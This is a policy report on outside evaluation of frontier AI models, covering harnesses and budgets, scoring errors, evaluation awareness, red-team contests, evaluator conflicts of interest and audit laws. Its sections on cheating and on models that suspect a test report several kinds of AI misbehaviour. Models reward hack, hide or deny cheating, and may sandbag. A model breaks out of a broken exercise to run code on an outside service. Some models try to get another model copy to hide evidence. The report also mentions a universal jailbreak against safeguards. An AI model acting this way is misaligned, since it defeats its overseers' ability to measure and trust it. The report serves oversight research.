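| The safeguards stop this attack | The strongest that a realistic attacker could build | What that attacker could afford | On, as customers get them |

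A weak harness, such as a plain chat window in a hacking exercise, can hide an ability completely. The token budget can matter as much. OpenAI reports that in a UK AISI test of hacking on a simulated network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the higher score is a lower bound on ability.

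A low success rate can also make a model seem safer than it is. Suppose each attempt at a cyberattack costs $50 in computing and 5 percent of attempts succeed. The expected cost of one success is $50 divided by 0.05, or $1,000, which many criminal groups could afford. This assumes the attacker can keep trying and tell when an attempt has worked. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the expected cost per success alongside the success rate.

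When comparing models, equal test conditions matter more than ideal ones. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, it retested models under the new set-up so that their scores would remain comparable. The test must also be hard enough to show differences between models. OpenAI's report on o3 gave it the same score as the older o1, 59 percent, on a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in which each question has one right answer. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. An official who saw only the first pair of scores could have concluded that the new model knew no more virology than the old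 one.

OpenAI asks outside evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. It also suggests an open-source version of Codex as a common harness for comparing coding agents. The baseline makes sense because many customers use the models in Codex. The common harness is less obviously fair, because OpenAI's software may suit OpenAI's models best. An evaluator can reduce this worry by running every model in several harnesses and reporting all the scores.

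Safeguard testers should have about the same skill and resources as the attacker the official is worried about. UK AISI's experts built a custom harness to test GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, and found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Testers who had only typed simple prompts might have reported that the safeguards held. A test can also overstate the danger if the testers spend far more than any likely attacker would.

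A fourth kind of claim is about how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users. OpenAI does not try to settle how outsiders should test these claims. Officials who worry about loss of control need this kind of evidence, which is the hardest to get.

### Cheating and other errors in the score

METR often expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. It measures how long human experts take to complete each task, then estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading too much into the number. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

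Cheating can greatly inflate a model's estimated time horizon. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

UK AISI has looked for the same problem in its hacking exercises. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, by breaking the rules of a task or going outside its scope. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. UK AISI used another AI system to spot the attempts, and treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because that system may have missed some.

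Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning either. UK AISI therefore has staff read the transcripts of all the capability evaluations it publishes. As far as it knows, cheating has not inflated those results, but it cannot rule out unnoticed cheating.

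Broken tasks usually lower a score. UK AISI once misconfigured a hacking exercise, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying other ways to get the answer, and in doing so ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert, though it did no damage. An official who saw only that the model failed the exercise might have concluded that it was bad at hacking.

Refusals also lower a score, and leaked answers raise it. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. If it refused 20 questions and another 10 had no correct answer, it got 50 of the remaining 70 right, or 71 percent. If 25 of those 70 questions were also in its training data and it got all 25 right, it answered 25 of the other 45 correctly, or 56 percent. The same answers can support a score of 50, 71 or 56 percent, and an official needs the counts of refused, flawed and leaked questions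 to judge which is fair. Evaluators can limit leaks by writing new questions and keeping them private.

Some tests have too few questions to distinguish a modest improvement from luck. In 2025, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model scores 60 percent on 33 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 43 to 77 percent, even if every question is flawless.

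A test can also run out of hard tasks. By May 2026, METR considered its time horizons unreliable above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. But these results may overstate how much real work a model can do, because METR has found that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

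### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which evaluators call sandbagging, or behave better than it would elsewhere.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to think that high scores could lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored between 99.6 and 100 percent, so it showed little sign of holding back. But OpenAI reports that in 52 percent of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with zero percent in samples without that set-up. The scenario itself probably prompted this recognition, so 52 percent is unlikely to be GPT-5.5's usual rate.

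UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, later reported a higher figure for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, though it did not necessarily believe this or act on it. The two percentages come from different tests, so they cannot show which model is more suspicious.

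A model's awareness that it is being tested does little to undermine a high capability score, since a model can't pass a hard biology test just by knowing that it is a test. It makes a low score harder to trust, because the model may have underperformed on purpose. It most weakens a finding that a model behaved well, because the model may have done so only because it knew it was being tested. When researchers deleted o3's thoughts about testing from its reasoning, the model's covert misbehaviour nearly doubled.

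Suppose that evaluators run an alignment test 1,000 times and the model never misbehaves, but in 96 percent of the runs it writes that it may be in a test. That leaves only 40 runs in which it doesn't. Forty clean runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate as high as about 7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even those runs may not show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, since it can suspect one without writing it down. An official should ask whether the evaluators also tried more realistic versions of the test, and whether the model behaved differently in them.

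### Errors peculiar to crowds

Public events and prize competitions can suffer from all these errors, and from others that arise because many people take part.

Contest participants choose to enter, so they may differ from real attackers. They tend to be people who enjoy breaking chatbots and have time for it. Someone who plans to make a biological weapon has good reason not to reveal an effective attack for a small prize. A crowd may therefore be better than most criminals at getting around refusals, but worse than a trained microbiologist at judging whether a dangerous answer would work. Participants may also choose which attempts the judges see, as they did at DEF CON in 2023, so officials need the number of attempts as well as the number of submissions.

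Duplicates can make one weakness look like many. If 80 of 100 successful attacks are variations on one idea, the organisers have found at most 21 different attacks. Duplicates can also help to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a model and another team, working separately, finds 30, 20 of which the first team also found. The first team has found two-thirds of the flaws the second team found. If it has found the same fraction of all the flaws in the model, there are about 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams looked for the easiest flaws, which is likely when there are prizes for speed.

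Even if judges are usually right, most of the failures they flag can be false alarms. Suppose a model fails in 20 of 1,000 conversations and the judges catch 18 of those failures. If they also wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 980 conversations, they add 49 false alarms. Only 18 of the 67 flagged conversations, or 27 percent, are real failures, and the measured failure rate is more than three times the true rate.

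A high rate of agreement between judges can also be misleading. If two judges each reject 90 percent of submissions at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Organisers should have several judges grade some of the same submissions separately, then report how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce.

People competing for prizes concentrate on whatever pays. At DEF CON in 2024, participants mass-produced single jailbreaks until the judges stopped paying for them. Organisers can correct such abuse, but no set of rules rewards every kind of attack. If a competition offers nothing for attacks that take a month to prepare, their absence from the results is not evidence that a model can resist them.

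A crowd's best evidence is usually a working example of a weakness, because an official can ask an expert to repeat it. It is much harder to infer how common the weakness is or how many others there are.

### Which standards help?

Several groups have proposed standards for outside evaluations. OpenAI's playbook and a standard called STREAM cover what a report should contain. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers evaluators' independence. The AI Assurance Levels cover how much of what a company says an auditor accepts without checking.

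OpenAI recommends that reports cover six items:

- the claim that the evaluation supports
- the content of the tasks
- the exact system tested, including its harness and safeguards
- the budget, including retries and cost
- the methods of elicitation
- the checks for errors, and how any confirmed cases affected the score

This list would expose most of the errors in an ordinary capability test, and it is short enough for an official to use. But OpenAI is advising the people who test its own models, and it makes the details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", an exception that a developer could interpret broadly. The list also has no item for who reviewed the report before publication.

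STREAM is narrower and more demanding. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests in which models answer chemistry and biology questions. It doesn't cover red-teaming or studies of human uplift. Under STREAM, a report should give an example question, the scores of human experts, the level of agreement between graders, and what result would have changed the conclusion.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports that developers published in spring 2025. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria, and none met the other seven. For its best-scoring test, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. None of the three reports fully described elicitation or stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

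Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models on six tests, but left out human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other studies, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. One of those comparisons understated the experts' ability because they had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, the results are much more worrying than a modest improvement over the previous Gemini model.

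Reed and colleagues helped write STREAM, so they were judging companies against their own standard. They acknowledge that others might grade some criteria differently, and they asked the companies to point out disagreements. They also thought reports had generally become more detailed, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to current practice. A developer could also meet every criterion with a detailed report of a bad test.

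The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, addresses evaluators' independence. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their pay should not depend on the result. These rules can make deliberate bias less likely, but an independent evaluator can still use a broken task or too small a budget.

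Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher AAL means that the auditor has ruled out more ways the conclusion could be wrong, including deception by the company. AALs are separate from the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues use.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need better elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
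| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, including hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

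An auditor at AAL-1 largely accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2, and would cost several million dollars a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

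A higher level, like deeper access, matters most when an audit finds nothing dangerous. But it does not guarantee a good test, because an auditor with complete access could still ask the wrong biology questions.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how quickly that can happen. METR (2026) published its summary on 9 November, but the observations dated from 23 September and were based on remote access and some information from Anthropic. Four days before the summary, METR had published its much better-informed assessment of research at the company. METR dated its observations and directed readers to the newer assessment, as any evaluator should.

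### A checklist applied to one report

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. An official could check the report with eight questions:

| Question | Answer for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| What is the claim? | The model cannot fully automate AI research. This is a claim about its best performance. |
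| What did the evaluators test? | The final model and a "railfree" version, presumably with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the raw reasoning. |
| Were the harness and budget strong enough? | Unclear. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, and METR refers to its own standard harness, but the report gives no token budget. |
| Did the model cheat? | Yes, more than any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. |
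| Did it recognise the test? | METR saw substantial awareness and reasoning about the test environment, but gives no rate. |
| Could the test measure a model this capable? | Probably not. Two of METR's three estimates are far above the 16 hours at which its measurements become unreliable. |
| What else supports the conclusion? | Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. |
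| Who could change the report? | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result. |

The answer about cheating matters most. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

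Each of the three methods can skew the estimate. Counting these attempts as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. METR does not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement, so an official should not quote the 11.3-hour figure alone or use it to rank GPT-5.6 Sol against another model.

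METR's conclusion therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It may well be right, since METR had no sign that the model was far ahead of its competitors. But the trend cannot reveal a sudden jump, and the benchmark scores came from the company under evaluation. Among the assurance levels, this is closest to AAL-1.

METR was also somewhat reassured that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI caught and reported incidents. It took this as a sign that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. This argument is weaker than the rest of the report, because catching open misbehaviour is limited evidence about catching well-hidden misbehaviour, and the incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR adds that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they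 might have learned to avoid detection. If so, an official needs to know what evidence would be reassuring. METR says that tests before release cannot settle the matter without deep access to the company's internal systems.

The report is a good example of honesty about a failed measurement. METR published all three estimates, explained why it trusted none of them, and warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. An official who needed a firmer answer could ask OpenAI for the benchmark results behind METR's judgement, including the harnesses and budgets used, and ask METR to rerun the long tasks after fixing the flaws the model exploited.

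## Who pays the evaluators, and how does that affect their findings?

METR takes no payment from AI companies, yet OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators can depend heavily on companies that don't pay them, so officials who ask only about money will miss some conflicts of interest.

| Conflict | How it could distort a finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
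| The company under test pays | The evaluator softens a report to win the next contract | Apollo Research generally charges for its work |
| The company controls access | The evaluator avoids giving offence so that the company will invite it back | METR's pilot with four developers in 2026 |
| The evaluator has other business with the company | It protects a larger source of income | Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers |
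| The two share a director or funder | Someone has an interest in both the test and the result | A Gray Swan co-founder sits on OpenAI's board |
| Staff move between them | People go easy on former colleagues or possible employers | An Anthropic employee left to join METR |

These examples show only that a conflict of interest exists. Some evaluators may also have a second one. Tech Policy Press points out that people who leave AI companies to become evaluators may still own shares they cannot sell for some time. They could lose money if their report lowered the company's value.

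### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, the non-profit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI's o3 soon scored 25.2 percent, up from a previous best of 2 percent. Epoch did not disclose until around the time of that result that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark and owns them. OpenAI can see every problem and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the problems and answers. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore study the test in advance.

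The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3. It then named OpenAI as a funder, but did not explain until later who owned the problems or could see them. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. According to a forum post reported by The Decoder, the mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch has acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

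There seems to be no public evidence that OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems raised o3's score. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept to this agreement. A developer could also benefit without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

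The 50 problems with secret solutions can help detect a large advantage from OpenAI's access, but not a small one. A model that scored 25 percent on the other 250 should get 12 or 13 of the 50 right. A score of 3 would be strong evidence that the access had helped, but a score of 10 could easily be bad luck. Epoch was still finishing this set when it explained the arrangement, after o3's record.

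Epoch AI gets most of its income from grants and donations, and it also has contracts with Britain's science department and large AI companies such as Google. Its maths benchmark, FrontierMath, does not test for dangerous abilities, but governments use Epoch for other work, such as the European Commission's contract on loss of control. Epoch has promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start in future projects.

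### Gray Swan, Scale AI and Faculty

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, which runs the prize competitions. According to Datadog's speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, he also co-founded Gray Swan and chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee. Seven months after he joined the board, Gray Swan's competition with UK AISI tested OpenAI's models, and OpenAI paid part of the prize money.

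There is no sign that this helped OpenAI. Anthropic's models did best in both of the large competitions, and in the first one participants did not know whose model they were attacking. Anthropic uses Gray Swan's platform and proposed the second competition, which could raise suspicions of bias in its favour. But programs checked most of the agents' actions in that competition, which leaves little room for favouritism in the scoring. Bias could more easily affect decisions about which attacks to study and which results to publish.

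Kolter's position could also affect OpenAI's decisions, because his committee may have to judge evidence from a company he helped found. Those judgements have become more important because, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that it would put safety and security before financial considerations.

Scale AI had a more direct commercial conflict when the US AI Safety Institute authorised it to test models, because the developers whose models it might test were also potential customers for its training data. If a model trained on Scale's data failed Scale's tests, both companies would look bad. In June 2025, Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale and hired its chief executive. No result is known to have been affected, but no results for named models are public, so outsiders cannot check.

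UK AISI paid Faculty, a British company, to map the defences of selected closed models. Jolly (2025) reported in *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* that Faculty also resells AI models, notably OpenAI's, and advises government and industry on using them. If OpenAI's models were among those selected, Faculty was looking for weaknesses in a product it sells. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* reports that Faculty's testing for the institute dates back to 2023 and that its government contracts are worth at least £26.6 million.

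Press coverage in January 2025 concentrated on Faculty's work on military drones. Faculty told The Guardian (2025) that it had rigorous ethical policies and a decade of experience in AI safety, but did not answer questions about whether its drones might use lethal force. Digital Watch's *Faculty AI develops AI for military drones* reports that members of the Green Party were among those worried about conflicts of interest. The drone work may be a good reason for public concern, but it gives Faculty no obvious motive to misjudge a chatbot, whereas reselling OpenAI's models does. Nobody has shown that the reselling affected a result, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing because Faculty reports to UK AISI.

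The Guardian disclosed in the same article that its owner has a stake in Faculty through a venture fund. An evaluation report could make a similar disclosure in one sentence.

### A small field

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and later joined the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026, while still a senior adviser at the institute's successor, CAISI, he joined the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI and became a member of Kolter's safety committee.

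The OpenAI Foundation says Christiano will recuse himself at CAISI from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusing himself from all evaluations is sensible, because a harsh report on Anthropic could help OpenAI as much as a lenient report on OpenAI. But it also means a small government centre can no longer use one of its most experienced people for one of its main tasks.

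*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Christiano is married to one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. METR replied that he joined OpenAI's board after the investigation had ended, but did not say whether he and OpenAI were already discussing a seat while it was going on. Nobody has presented evidence that the relationship affected the findings. METR's policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict that it cannot remove.

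AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true and explain why conflicts of interest are common, but they don't make those conflicts harmless. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies.

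Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Any bias from shared beliefs would presumably make an evaluator's findings more alarming, while dependence on companies would make them more reassuring, but officials cannot assume that the two effects cancel out.

### What METR accepts and what it left out

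METR receives money from UK AISI and the EU AI Office, and otherwise relies on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Doing without the companies' money is hard because METR has to compete with them for staff, as its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains. METR seems to be managing, since its *Updates* page records commitments of about $71 million over the six months to August 2026.

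METR accepts free model access and tokens. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes METR's work on the Hugging Face breach, for which two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI paid METR no fee but covered the tokens METR used, which METR estimated were worth about $400,000.

An organisation with $71 million in commitments could have paid for those tokens, but only OpenAI could grant access to its offices and records. OpenAI also had to agree what the investigators would look at. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen during training, which an official trying to prevent another breach would badly want to know.

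METR says that its need for strong working relationships with companies influenced both the design of its 2026 pilot with four developers, the Frontier Risk Report, and smaller judgements during the work. It let companies leave the pilot silently and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. The report omits some interesting supporting details without noting the omission, because METR did not consider them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. In some cases METR also left out an unflattering claim.

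METR stands by its conclusions anyway. It says it left out unflattering claims when they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment, and that the report notes any redaction important to its conclusions.

The first of these reasons is sound only if METR also left out weak and minor claims that were flattering. If it left out only unflattering ones, the companies would look somewhat better than the evidence justified, even if each omission was reasonable. METR's account of its restraint mentions only unflattering claims. Still, the effect on the main conclusion was probably small. METR told four companies that their own AI agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, and an evaluator trying to please them would be unlikely to write that.

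METR has published other unwelcome findings about companies it depends on. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. In November it criticised Anthropic's account of its own research speed. These reports are good evidence that dependence does not silence METR, but outsiders don't know how many criticisms, if any, it decided not to make.

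Companies can also influence an evaluation before it starts by choosing who does it and what the evaluators may see. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of the promise.

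Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, said that if an employee not on an approved list contacted its assessors, they would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That requirement might well deter an employee with a safety concern from contacting them. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

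*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety claims are wrong.

### Should the company under test pay?

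Evaluators disagree about whether to take companies' money. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It accepts credits for using models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI took no compensation for testing a Google model in 2026, but its report to Google was confidential and the public got no score. Refusing payment therefore does not guarantee that the results will be made public.

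Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, as they do in established industries. It does not let its fee depend on the result, and it refuses grants or investments from companies it tests or expects to test. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation. FAR.AI also charges, explaining in *We are committed to transparency* that it does not want to subsidise private companies.

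If donors pay to test the products of some of the world's richest companies, they subsidize those companies with money that could fund other research. Fees from the companies could also support many more evaluators than donations can. But even if the fees can't depend on the result, evaluators still have an incentive to be lenient, because a company can choose a different evaluator next time.

Brundage founded AVERI in January 2026, after working on policy at OpenAI. He and his colleagues use the term "auditee pays" for the arrangement in which a company pays its own auditor. They worry that companies will shop for favourable auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They cite financial auditing as proof that outsiders can examine confidential information under controlled terms. Brundage has also cited it as a warning, arguing that without an explicit policy on payment,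 AI auditing will gradually come to rely on companies' money and weak standards.

In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. An auditor who challenged Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk.

A company that shops around for an evaluator can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators estimate how often a safeguard fails. The true rate is 50 percent, but each evaluator's methods tend to put the estimate too high or too low by around 10 points. If the company knows from past reports which evaluator is most lenient and hires that one, the estimate it publishes will average about 38 percent. A declaration of interests would not reveal this bias.

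Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed the rules for about half of a group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

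The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much each one helped. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than a test of whether an AI model would deceive its operators. But the experiment is still strong evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt results, and that changing who chooses and pays the evaluators can improve them.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

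Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. Disclosure takes little effort, and it would have helped the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath. It would work only if evaluators also refused contracts that let a company keep its role secret. Even then, disclosure does not remove a bias, and officials would still not know how much to discount a result. Disclosure also has to cover more than cash. METR could truthfully say that it received no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but that would leave out $400,000 worth of tokens.

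They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. These would make it harder for evaluators to favor a future employer, but they would also keep recent inside knowledge out of a small field. A researcher who has just left Anthropic probably knows better than any outsider where its safeguards are weak, and much of that knowledge would be out of date after a year. A narrower rule could let such people advise on a test but not write its conclusions, and require them to sell any shares they can.

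Under pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. No evaluator would then lose a fee by criticising one company, provided that companies could not cut their contributions after a bad report. Brundage has also suggested a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. That would deal with the problem of the five honest evaluators, which pooled funding alone would not do if companies could still choose their evaluators.

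*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, combines the two ideas. It proposes that the US government create a clearinghouse that accredits auditors against minimum standards, collects fees from AI companies and assigns an auditor to each audit. UK AISI and CAISI also test models, so the paper somewhat overstates the need when it says that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors that companies select. But most private evaluators with deep access do depend on a company's invitation.

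The proposal's main weakness is that the fees are opt-in. A company with something to hide could stay out, unless customers or the government treated its absence as a bad sign. The clearinghouse also needs enough auditors to choose from. For example, it might accredit 20 auditors, of which only four can test for biological risks, and two of those might be disqualified by recent ties to the developer. The developer would then have an even chance of guessing its auditor, and the two remaining auditors would know that they will audit it again. A clearinghouse would also do little to improve auditors' access if the company could still decide what they saw.

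Someone also has to check the auditors' work. After Enron and other scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are.

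A body that inspected AI audits could deter careless or lenient work that no disclosure rule would catch. If it re-examined one audit in ten, an auditor who did five a year would have about a 41 percent chance of an inspection in any year. Because there are so few frontier developers, it could probably check a larger share. But it would need access to the same models and records as the original auditor, and it would have to start before the company replaced the model. It would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts, so some inspectors would be reviewing former colleagues.

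Government approval of the standards would give the body authority, but also give politicians a way to influence it. Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, but still want direct government oversight of auditing firms. A government that wanted AI companies to move faster could approve weak standards or underfund the body. Fixed-term appointments and a guaranteed income from fees would make that harder, though Congress could change either.

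## What do laws require of outside assessment?

Few laws require a developer to let outsiders assess anything. In the EU, companies that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to have outsiders test their riskiest models, with exceptions. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. California has rules for AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one, and New York does not require audits.

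The rules also differ in focus. The EU's Code focuses on testing models, Illinois's rules on whether companies keep their published promises, and California's new laws on whether auditors are competent and independent. The table covers only rules already adopted.

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo assessment | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with exceptions | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million a year | Nobody | Nobody |
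| What outsiders assess | The model | The developer's compliance with its duties on safety plans and reports | Whatever the developer chooses | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Who does it | Qualified evaluators whom the company chooses | A qualified auditor whom the developer chooses | From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law | No audit rule |
| When | Before the model goes on the market | Every year from 1 January 2028 | No duty | No duty |
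| Independence | Evaluators must be free of the company's control | No financial interest in each other, and no pay that depends on the result | Registered auditors may not have interests that would impair their judgement | No audit rule |
| Who receives the report | The EU AI Office, along with the company's own report | The developer, which sends a redacted copy to two state offices | The client | No audit rule |
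| What the public sees | A summary of the company's report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | A summary and a redacted copy | How far outside evaluators took part in risk assessments | The same as in California |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. These are the most capable models, whose failures could do serious harm across the EU. The Act does not require outsiders to do the testing. The commitment to use outside testers comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

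Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. Evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models and keep information secure. Signatories must give them adequate access and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without permission.

A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full assessment. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

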